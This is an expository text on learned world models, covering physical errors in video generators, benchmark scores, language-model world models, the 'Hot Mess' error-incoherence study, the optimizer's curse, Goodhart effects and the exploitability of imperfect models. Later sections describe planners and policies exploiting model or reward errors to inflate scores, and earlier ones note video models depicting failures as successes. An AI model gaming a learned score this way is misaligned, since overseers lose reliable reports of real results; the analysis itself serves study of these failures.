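An action-conditioned video world model learns from video paired with a record of the actions taken during it. For the pushed cup, that means footage of the table and a log of the gripper's movements. An encoder compresses each frame into a shorter list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives the compressed recent frames and an action, and learns to predict the compressed frames that come next. *MEND* (2026) describes a design in which engineers train the encoder before the predictor and then keep it fixed.

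Most video generators are *diffusion models*. During training, engineers mix random noise ε into a real video *V*, and the network *D* has to recover the original from the noisy version and a condition *c*. One common form of the loss is

E‖*V* − *D*(α*V* + βε, *c*)‖²,

where α and β set the amount of noise. The condition can be a caption, the opening frames or a series of actions. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Each step aims at a conditional mean, but together they lead to one sharp video out of the many possible ones. A diffusion model therefore doesn't have to blur different futures together, as a deterministic weather model does, and its mistakes can look like real events.

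The loss contains no term for mass, contact or hidden objects, so it constrains them only through their effect on the picture, which can be tiny. A video of 32 frames at 128 by 128 pixels has about 524,000 pixels. Suppose a white ball of 50 pixels on a black background is in the wrong place in the last eight frames. Each of those frames has 100 wrong pixels, 50 where the ball should be and 50 where it is. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, the total squared error is 800. A video that is 0.04 too bright everywhere has about the same error, because 0.04² × 524,000 ≈ 840. Compression changes these proportions but doesn't add a term for physics to the loss.

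As with the T-shaped blocks that look alike, a picture doesn't show a cup's mass, so even a perfect model could only show it sliding the way cups that look like it typically do. An object behind a screen has no pixels, and the loss penalizes forgetting it only if it reappears before the clip ends. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identifies the loss as a likely cause of physical errors. It also points to the training videos, which contain many common motions and cinematic edits but few clean demonstrations of physical constraints.

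### Learning motion from simple scenes

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether such training produces general physical rules. The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a curve. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers then compared the balls' velocities in the generated videos with those in the simulator.

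A model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 on constant motion at speeds and sizes within its training range, close to the 0.010 that came from the measurement method alone. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce a smaller model's error outside the range, which was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

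Models trained only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0) tended to change the speed of a ball in between to match one of the two groups. When the gap between the training speeds was narrower, they mostly kept the right speed. In another test, models trained on fast balls made slow ones speed up. When the training videos also included mirror images, with balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes turned round and went the other way. Someone who knew the training speeds could have predicted the change of speed, but not which balls would turn round.

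Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", because the model imitates the most similar training example. To find out which features decide similarity, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it a blue ball. The ball stayed blue but became a square, and the model kept colour over shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Across all pairs of features, colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape, although the model mostly combined some pairs well, such as size and velocity.

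The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, each scene contained four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which gives 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues held ten of them back and asked people to mark physically abnormal videos:

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal, trained combinations | Abnormal, new combinations | Image similarity, new combinations |
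|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% | 0.943 |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% | 0.950 |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% | 0.951 |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table can't separate the two effects. It does show that a video's appearance is a weak guide to whether its physics is right. The similarity score in the last column, which compares brightness, contrast and structure with the true video, barely changed while the share of abnormal videos fell from two thirds to a tenth. Some failures depended on a single pixel, for example whether a ball was narrow enough to fit through a gap.

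### Scores of current video models

Kang and colleagues' models were far smaller than today's and were trained only on coloured shapes. Researchers now test large models on realistic scenes, but most of these tests give the model a caption instead of actions, which makes a correct video harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) observes that an apple in a generated video may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene, or because the prompt described the fall.

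Video models usually depict objects more accurately than events. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), an automated test, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics. Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. In *Physion-Eval*, human experts examined more than 12,000 videos from five models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast, and found at least one physical error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person videos. The researchers chose scenes with clear physical interactions, so ordinary generated videos probably have fewer errors.

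Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, measured physical quantities such as size, speed and momentum with specialized vision software and checked them against physical laws. These are some of the scores out of 100 for videos made from text:

| Model | Following the prompt | Picture and motion quality | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 18.7 |
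| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 24.8 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 25.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 30.0 |

The prompt-following score rises by 37 points from the weakest model to the strongest, while the mechanics score rises by 11. The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a 30 in one column isn't directly comparable with a 92 in another. Differences within a column are more informative. The physical scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.77).

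Physics scores that depend on an AI judge may be too high. In *PVBench*, a vision-language model asked to score the same physical properties directly gave full marks 74% of the time. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for the measured quantities. In *Physion-Eval*, Gemini 3.0 Pro missed at least 74% of the videos with errors that untrained viewers could easily spot.

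*PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) tests video models on 245 captions, each describing a cause and its result, such as someone turning a lamp's switch and the lamp lighting up. Before generating any videos, the team listed what each should show and what would count as a violation. People checked every verdict. Videos were both faithful to the caption and physically plausible 44.2% of the time for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, 36.2% for Veo 3.1, and 14.9% for the best open model.

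A quarter of all the videos never showed the event. A test that scored only plausibility would reward such videos, because a lamp that nobody touches, for example, violates no physical law. The small open model Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B would have ranked second of ten on plausibility alone, but it came eighth on the combined measure. When a video did show the whole event, its physics was plausible 74% of the time.

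### Predicting a chain of events

The captions in *PhyRubric* state the outcome, so the test measures whether a model can depict a result rather than predict it. Li, Xu and colleagues came closer to testing prediction in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026). They built 50 scenes in a physics simulator, such as rows of dominoes, and gave nine open models the first frame and a description of the starting conditions. Each model had to generate the chain of events that followed.

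The motion score is the area where both the generated and the simulated video showed movement, divided by the area where either did. It averaged 0.194 ignoring timing, but only 0.043 when the movement also had to occur at the right moment. Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt raised the second figure to 0.067. Stretching and shifting the generated video in time to best fit the simulation brought it to 0.104. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, since details too small to see in the first frame can affect the moment a stack falls. But in a sample of 90 videos, 84% of first failures were more basic errors, in which objects did not stay consistent or an expected event did not happen.

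Li and colleagues then changed one thing in a scene, such as an object's position, size or mass, and simulated it again. When the mass changed, the first frame stayed the same and only the text differed. Under every type of change, the models did poorly both at altering the motion that should change and at preserving the rest. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical although the change should have mattered, and others differed in the wrong way. A planner relies on such differences when it compares a light push with a hard one. The test did not include the leading commercial models, which might do better.

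### Errors that recur and errors that look random

Several kinds of error recur across models. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks for objects that move without a force, change shape, flow unnaturally, pass through each other or float. It chose the five physical laws behind these checks partly because models often broke them, and the list is still a fair description of common errors. In *PhyRubric*, the two most common violations were missing consequences, at 24%, and objects that appeared, vanished, jumped or multiplied, at 20%. *PVBench* tested twelve configurations, with text or a starting image as input, and in all of them materials and mechanics had the two lowest of seven scores.

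When a video model fails to keep objects solid and permanent, other errors may follow. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) argues that a model in which objects pass through each other can't produce a valid collision or show what happens when a support is removed. The paper also presents a model built to address these failures. In a blind comparison by 20 people, it came first of four models that continue a given video, even though its pictures were much less detailed than the others'. This suggests that suitable training can reduce these errors.

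Generated videos also tend to drift towards what is typical. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) describes a generated video in which someone uses a book as a hammer. The book starts out as a solid tool, then moves like a soft object and fails to drive in the nail. In *GeoFlip Preview* (2026), moving a chair's legs closer together should make it tip over, but MiniMax H3 kept it upright before and after the change. These cases resemble Kang and colleagues' blue ball that turned into a square, although nobody can check which training example was nearest for a large commercial model.

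These patterns let us predict the kind of error more often than its direction. In one *PhyRubric* video, a toy fire engine's lights are already on before a finger reaches the button, while in other videos the expected effect never happens. *Physion-Eval* found that abrupt changes over time were among the most common errors in both outside and first-person views, but which object changes, and when, varies from video to video. Model rankings also vary by viewpoint. Kling 2.5 had the lowest share of faulty videos from an outside view (73.8%), but Wan 2.2 had the lowest from a first-person view (83.5%, compared with 96.4% for Kling).

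The direction of the error may be easier to predict when the prompt sets a goal. *VGI-Bench* (2026) reports that models under strong pressure to complete a task may produce a picture that looks like success at the expense of physical causality. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that a robot's video model tended to show failures as successes, which could mislead any robot that plans with it.

Most of these benchmarks can't show how much of the error is random. *PhyRubric* and *PVBench* fixed the random seed, and *PhyRubric* made only one video per caption, at least for its open models. A chair that stays upright in one video might tip over in the next nine. To separate consistent bias from random error, researchers would need to generate many videos from the same prompt and compare their average with the truth.

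### World models inside language models

Training also rewards language models for producing plausible continuations of text. If a character in a story puts a cup in a box and carries the box to the kitchen, the model has to represent somehow that the cup moved too in order to continue the story correctly. It may thus learn a world model without being trained on states and actions. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews evidence that language models form such representations, for example of the position in a board game or of places on a map. It also cites studies in which models lost track of the state over several steps, or failed after small changes to a problem's structure.

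Some agents use this ability explicitly. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model reads a description of a game's state, a possible move and the rules it has worked out so far. It then describes the next state and the likely reward. The agent does this for each possible move and compares the results. Other agents make predictions throughout the text of their plans. For example, an agent might write that a door is now unlocked and then plan to walk through it.

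If the door is still locked, that sentence is false, but it stays in the text the model reads at every later step, so the error feeds back as it does in a weather rollout. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe how such invented facts persist and affect later decisions. They combined a language agent with a small separate model trained to predict transitions between states. The small model proposes the outline of a plan, and the system keeps the agent's predictions consistent with it. On four planning benchmarks, the combination completed more tasks and carried fewer invented states into later steps. All four benchmarks are networks of states and moves, which are much simpler to model than a kitchen.

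Simply making a world model available helps less. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents built on vision-language models consult a generative world model before acting. Some agents consulted it in fewer than 1% of cases. They misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts, and having the tool or being forced to use it sometimes worsened their results by up to 5%. Qian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents' poor judgement about when to simulate, how to interpret a prediction and how to use it. Song and Cai's system leaves the agent fewer such choices, which may be why it benefited. A better world model alone therefore might not improve an agent's decisions.

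### Consistent and inconsistent failures

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models fail the same way each time or differently each time. They measured the models' answers and actions rather than their world models. A model could predict the world accurately and still act erratically, or it could repeat a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to its predictions. The study is relevant because it uses repeated sampling to separate consistent errors from varying ones, which the video benchmarks don't do.

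The researchers generally collected at least 30 responses to each question from the same model. They split the error into bias and variance, but over repeated responses to one question instead of over a class of cases. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance's share of the total:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

where the sums run over all questions. It is 0 if the model always responds in the same way and 1 if all its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on probabilities, but versions based on squared error and on right or wrong answers gave similar results. For programming tasks, they recorded which of a set of tests each attempt passed.

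Squared error can be calculated by giving each answer option a 1 if the model picks it and a 0 if not. A model that always picks B when A is correct has an error of 2, all of it bias. If a model instead picks A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its total error is 2(1 − *p*), its squared bias is 2(1 − *p*)² and its variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore *p*. If the model is right 90% of the time, 90% of its error counts as variance, even though it picks B every time it is wrong. High error-incoherence therefore means that it is hard to predict whether any one attempt will fail, but the failures can still consistently favor the same wrong answer.

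The tasks covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier and well behind current models. On every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the team also compared responses to the same question. Responses longer than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

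Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors of both kinds. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface, and ran them on their own output. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, which suggests that the larger networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

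From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the study's technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the everyday one, and that no result from its experiments could support conclusions about future alignment. The example above supports the first point, since a model that always makes the same mistake can score as highly incoherent. But when a model's wrong answers are all the same, a harder question lowers *p* and with it the error-incoherence, so this effect can't explain the rise the study found.

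*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle the conclusion because it groups questions by the length of the models' reasoning. Comparing responses to the same question partly addresses this, but the lengths were not assigned at random, and a response may be long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that a single number combines at least three failures with different causes and remedies.

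*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) raises the problem of a model whose outputs move steadily away from reality while remaining consistent with each other. The method used by Hägele and colleagues can record this as bias only when there are correct answers to compare against, and they acknowledge that they need well-defined targets. They also chose tasks in which the training goal and the intended goal roughly agreed, and they expect bias to dominate where the two differ.

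Repeated sampling can reduce the inconsistent part of the error. When the team averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but the bias stayed the same. An agent can average its predictions this way before it acts, but it usually can't take the same action 30 times and keep the average result.

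## Why planning turns model errors into overestimates

A planner keeps only the plan with the highest predicted score, which tends to be one whose score is too high. Selecting a plan this way doesn't reduce random errors as averaging predictions does.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

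The overestimate grows as the planner compares more options, but slowly. If all the plans are equally good, it averages, in standard deviations of the error:

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The last two figures come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014). Searching a million plans instead of 10,000 increases the overestimate by only about a quarter.

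Selection thus makes a random error predictable. Before the planner compares 100 pushes, the score of any particular push is as likely to be too high as too low. Once the planner picks the push with the highest score, that score can be too low only if all 100 errors were negative, which has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰.

The argument does not depend on the normal distribution. Let a plan's *overestimate* be its score minus its true value, and let the *loss* be how much less the chosen plan is really worth than the best one available. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, so

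overestimate of the chosen plan ≥ overestimate of the best plan + loss.

If the scores are unbiased, the overestimate of the best plan averages zero, because the errors don't affect which plan is truly best. The chosen plan's overestimate is then, on average, at least as large as the average loss, which is never negative. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof along these lines in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Even without averaging, whenever a planner picks an inferior plan, that plan's overestimate exceeds the best plan's by at least the loss.

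### Shared errors and clear winners

An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change how they rank. If a model omits a fixed penalty that applies to every push, all its scores are too high by the same amount and their order is still right. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses this in its bound on a planner's loss by subtracting the average error over all actions before measuring how wrong the model is.

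The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' errors are partly shared. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If the errors always match, that average is zero. A thousand slight variations of one push probably have similar errors, so searching through them may inflate the winning score no more than searching through a few unrelated plans.

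The curse also weakens when one plan is clearly better than the rest. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler consider three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the overestimate averages 0.54 (the original paper said 0.22) and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the overestimate averages 0.07 and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the gap between the winning score and the best true value is largest, on average, when all the options are equally good. In that paper's setting, a researcher compares several models on the same test data, and more data shrinks the errors. Rerunning a world model on the same plan does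 little to shrink its error, because most of the error repeats.

### Scores that are already corrected

Scores can avoid the optimizer's curse if each is a conditional mean, so that plans scoring 3 are worth 3 on average. Picking the highest of such scores introduces no bias, for the same reason that selecting weather forecasts by the forecast value does not. Smith and Winkler's estimates are unbiased in a different sense, which does not prevent the curse. They scatter around the true value, so a plan worth 3 scores 3 on average.

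Smith and Winkler therefore recommend replacing each score with the expected true value given that score before choosing. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, this halves every score. It can also change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, plan A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and plan B scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected scores are 3/2 = 1.5 for A and 2.5/1.25 = 2 for B, so B is the better choice. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know which distributions to use.

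Training on squared error does not provide this correction automatically. It teaches the model to predict the average next state, which can score much better than the outcomes it averages. Suppose the target is 5 cm away and the push makes a cup either slide 10 cm or tip over on the spot. The model predicts 5 cm, so a planner would choose this push because averaging makes it look perfect, even though the cup always ends up 5 cm from the target.

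Conditional means are also reliable only for cases drawn the same way as the training cases. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma for self-driving cars. A planner that stays with the actions in its data can hardly drive better than the drivers who produced that data. To do better, it has to consider actions such as braking later than those drivers did, for which the model's predictions are unreliable.

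### A disappointing plan can still be a good one

An inflated score does not by itself make the choice a bad one. Suppose now that the plans differ in quality, with true values and errors both following independent standard normal distributions. On average, half of any score is real:

| Plans compared | Winning score | True value of the winner | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
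| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The highest-scoring of 100 plans is worth only half its score on average, but that is still more than a plan picked at random, which is worth zero on average. Comparing more plans increases both the winner's true value and the amount by which its score overstates that value. If the errors had three times the standard deviation of the true values, the best of 100 plans would score 7.93 on average and be worth 0.79, which is still better than no planning.

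A robotics experiment shows the same separation. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, used a video-based world model to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. From each of 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources. They measured how far the robot ended up from its current subgoal, using squared distance in the model's compressed description of the scene, so lower is better:

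| Source of the plans | Average overoptimism | Actual error of the plan the model ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search through the model | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose plans for a given goal | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model greatly overestimated how well the plans from gradient search would work, but the one it ranked first still worked better than the one it picked from the recorded actions. Among eight search results, however, it identified the best one only 12.0% of the time, about the same as the 12.5% expected by chance, compared with 27.0% for recorded actions. One likely reason is that the search had already pushed all eight to excellent predicted scores, so the remaining differences between those scores were mostly error.

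### Heavy-tailed errors

The even split between value and error depends on the errors being normally distributed. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. Suppose true values are still standard normal, but the chance that the model overrates a plan by more than a large *x* is 1/*x*². The model then overrates one plan in 100 by more than 10 and one in 10,000 by more than 100. A true value above 10 occurs only about once in 10²³ plans, so a score above 10 almost always comes from a large error.

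Under these assumptions, plans that score above 10 are worth about 0.2 on average, and those that score above 100 are worth about 0.02. If the errors were normally distributed, a plan that scored 10 would be worth 5 on average. Searching harder therefore finds plans with higher scores but lower average value, and in the limit it does no better than picking at random.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both cases. They score each option by adding an independent error to its true value, and keep only the options that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept options falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail is light enough, as with the normal distribution, and true values have no upper limit, the average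 true value of the kept options rises without limit.

Keeping a policy close to a trusted one may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example, the trusted policy would reach an overestimate above 1,000 once in a million attempts. A new policy that reaches one once in 100 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10. Reaching an overestimate above 10,000 once in 1,000 attempts has the same effect with even less change in behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for language models, a policy can reach any average score this way while differing arbitrarily little from the original, as measured by the standard penalty.

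Planning can produce worse results than choosing at random if the model most overrates the worst plans. For example, a model trained without any examples of falling cups might overrate exactly the pushes that send a cup over the edge of a table. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, yet selecting more strongly for high estimated value makes the expected true value fall without limit.

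It is unclear how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though they doubt that the errors are independent of the true values. World models may differ, because their errors can be small within the training range and very large outside it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the ordinary optimizer's curse from cases like this, where an extreme choice falls outside the range in which the old relationship held, and describes these cases as harder to anticipate.

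The closest evidence involves a learned reward instead of a learned model of motion. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), planners controlled simulated robots using scores learned from preferences between behaviours. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task, so the search method was usually not the cause of the decline.

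### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* bounds how far a policy's score can be from its true value, given the model's error over one step. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002. It assumes that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its full amount, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The *effective horizon*, *h* = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

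Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than *h* in total. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in one step, for any state and action. If a cup really has a 1% chance of falling and the model gives it none, that step contributes an error of 0.01. For a model that gets the rewards right, the lemma states that every policy's score is within

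γδ*h*²

of its true value. One factor of *h* reflects the number of steps at which something can go wrong, and the other the number of later rewards that a mistake can affect. If the model also gets each reward wrong by up to some amount, *h* times that amount comes on top. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same growth with the square of the horizon for models with continuous states, provided that the model neither amplifies nor damps existing errors.

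Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observed that the original proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. They tracked the share that is still correct, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after *t* steps, and obtained the smallest bound that always holds. If the rewards are right, it is

*B* = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

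For δ = 0.01, the two bounds are:

| Effective horizon | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,000 |

A simple case reaches the new bound. Suppose a cup earns 1 point for each step it stays on the table and in reality never falls, but the model gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, the true value is 100 and the model underestimates it at 50.3. The lemma limits the size of errors but not their direction, so the tendency to overestimate comes from selection.

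The lemma also limits the loss from planning. By the earlier inequality, the loss is at most the chosen policy's overestimate minus the best policy's overestimate, and neither error can exceed *B* in size. So the policy that looks best in the model is at most 2*B* worse than the truly best one, or 1.65 out of 10 in the first row of the table.

### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

A model can be wrong about every score and still rank the policies correctly. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, base their definition of model exploitation on this order. A model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

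*J*(π) > *J*(π′) in reality, but *J*(π′) > *J*(π) in the model,

where *J* is the expected discounted total reward. For example, suppose a slow push is really worth 8 and a fast one 6. A model that scores them 7 and 9 is exploitable, while one that scores them 3 and 1 has larger errors but the right order.

Their main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, in which a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. It excludes models in which every policy has the same value. If the ranking of policies by value in the model differs at all from their ranking in reality, then any set of policies that contains an *open subset* includes two policies whose order is reversed. Such a set contains at least one policy and every policy that can be made by small enough changes to its probabilities.

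The idea of the proof is geometric. At each policy, the *gradient* is the list of rates at which the value changes as each probability changes. If the gradients in the model and in reality point in different directions, some adjustment raises the value in one and lowers it in the other. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. In reality, the value changes at a rate of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. In the model, the rates are 1 and 0.1. Raising the first probability by 0.001 and lowering the second by 0.02 then changes the real value by +0.001 and the model's value by 0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

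The alternative is that the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so if the gradients line up throughout a small region, they line up everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the two rankings must then be identical for all policies.

### The safe horizon

A reversed pair that differs by a thousandth of a point hardly matters, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if reality favours one policy by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. Adding these two differences shows that the errors on the two policies total more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. This is impossible if Lobel and Parr's bound *B* is at most ε. Solving *B* = ε for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*,

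*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

No such reversal can occur when the effective horizon is *H* or shorter. For ε = 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, the formula for *H* reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case model error of δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, making the model 100 times more accurate extends this limit from about one second to about ten.

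A planner can still lose more than ε within the safe horizon, because the guarantee excludes only cases in which both differences exceed ε. A policy may score slightly better in the model but be much worse in reality. Since *B* is at most ε, the loss can't exceed 2ε.

For physical systems, the formula can be far too pessimistic, because δ doesn't measure how far a prediction is from the true outcome. Suppose an engineer divides a table into 1 mm cells, and a deterministic model places the cup one cell away from where it always lands. The model gives the true outcome zero probability, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, although a 1 mm error may be harmless. A single badly modelled state also determines δ for the whole problem, even if no sensible policy ever visits it.

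Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a two-state problem that reaches the limit, so no formula based only on ε and δ can guarantee a longer horizon. Typical problems may be much safer. The paper gives two examples of exploitable models, each with three states and a horizon of 10. In the first, δ was 0.81 and the formula allowed reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest was 0.66. In the second, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was greater, at 4.35.

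### From a reversed pair to a bad plan

The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies only some of the steps needed to conclude that any error in a model misleads planners, although the title suggests that conclusion.

First, the theorem assumes that an imperfect model ranks some policies differently from the true model. This is nearly the same as assuming that some pair of policies is reversed, since the only other possibility is that the rankings differ solely over ties. The assumption can fail, because an imperfect model can preserve the order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mixed a true model with 30% random movement, giving δ = 0.14, and found no reversals among policies that varied a single probability. But when policies have many adjustable probabilities, the two rankings are very unlikely to match exactly, so the assumption is reasonable for most learned models.

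The theorem also requires the planner to search a set of policies that contains an open subset. Many planners instead compare a finite list, such as 1,000 sequences of pushes, which contains no open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with three policies: one takes the rewarded action in both states, one in a single state, and one in neither. Every possible model of how the states change ranks these three in the same order. The researchers found no general condition that rules out reversals in finite lists, so a short list may or may not allow them.

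Even if a reversed pair exists, it may not affect the choice. If three policies are really worth 10, 5 and 4 and the model scores them 10, 4 and 5, the model reverses the last two, but the planner still picks the best. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that take a fixed action in each state, and at least one of them is optimal. If the best of these policies leads the next by more than 2*B*, a planner that finds the one the model scores highest also finds the one that is really best.

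Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that reversals also exist among policies that are all close to optimal, so restricting the search to good policies does not eliminate them. But if two policies are both within 0.1 of the best in true value, choosing the worse one loses at most 0.1 compared with the other. The theorem by itself does not establish a minimum loss.

Experiments are thus needed to determine whether planners find harmful errors. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that a planner can fail by returning a plan the model overrates or by missing a good plan that the model ranks well. A failure in reality doesn't show which of these happened. Liu and colleagues could tell more in the maze experiment because they tracked predicted and actual results throughout the search. They split the direction of each search step into a part that improves the real outcome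 and a part that only increases the model's optimism. The first ten steps lowered the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, while the overoptimism had risen from 8.6 to 16.7. The extra search had mostly improved the model's score, while making the real result slightly worse.

Overestimates can have causes other than the search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow gradients with planners that sample plans at random. With plans of ten steps, all of them overestimated their returns by about 2, and there was no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. The overestimate was expected, because the estimate of long-term value was deliberately trained towards the upper end of the possible returns. To attribute an overestimate to exploitation, an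 experimenter has to show that it grows with the search or that the real result gets worse.

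## Experiments in which agents exploited model errors

The exploitability theorem does not show whether agents find harmful errors in practice. Testing this requires measuring a policy's score inside the model, its score in the true environment, and how the gap between the two changes as optimization continues.

A constant gap between the score inside the model and the true score does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the score inside the model rises from 50 to 90 while the true score rises from 40 to 60, the agent is gaining partly from the model's errors but is still improving. If the true score instead falls from 40 to 30, the extra optimization has made the policy worse.

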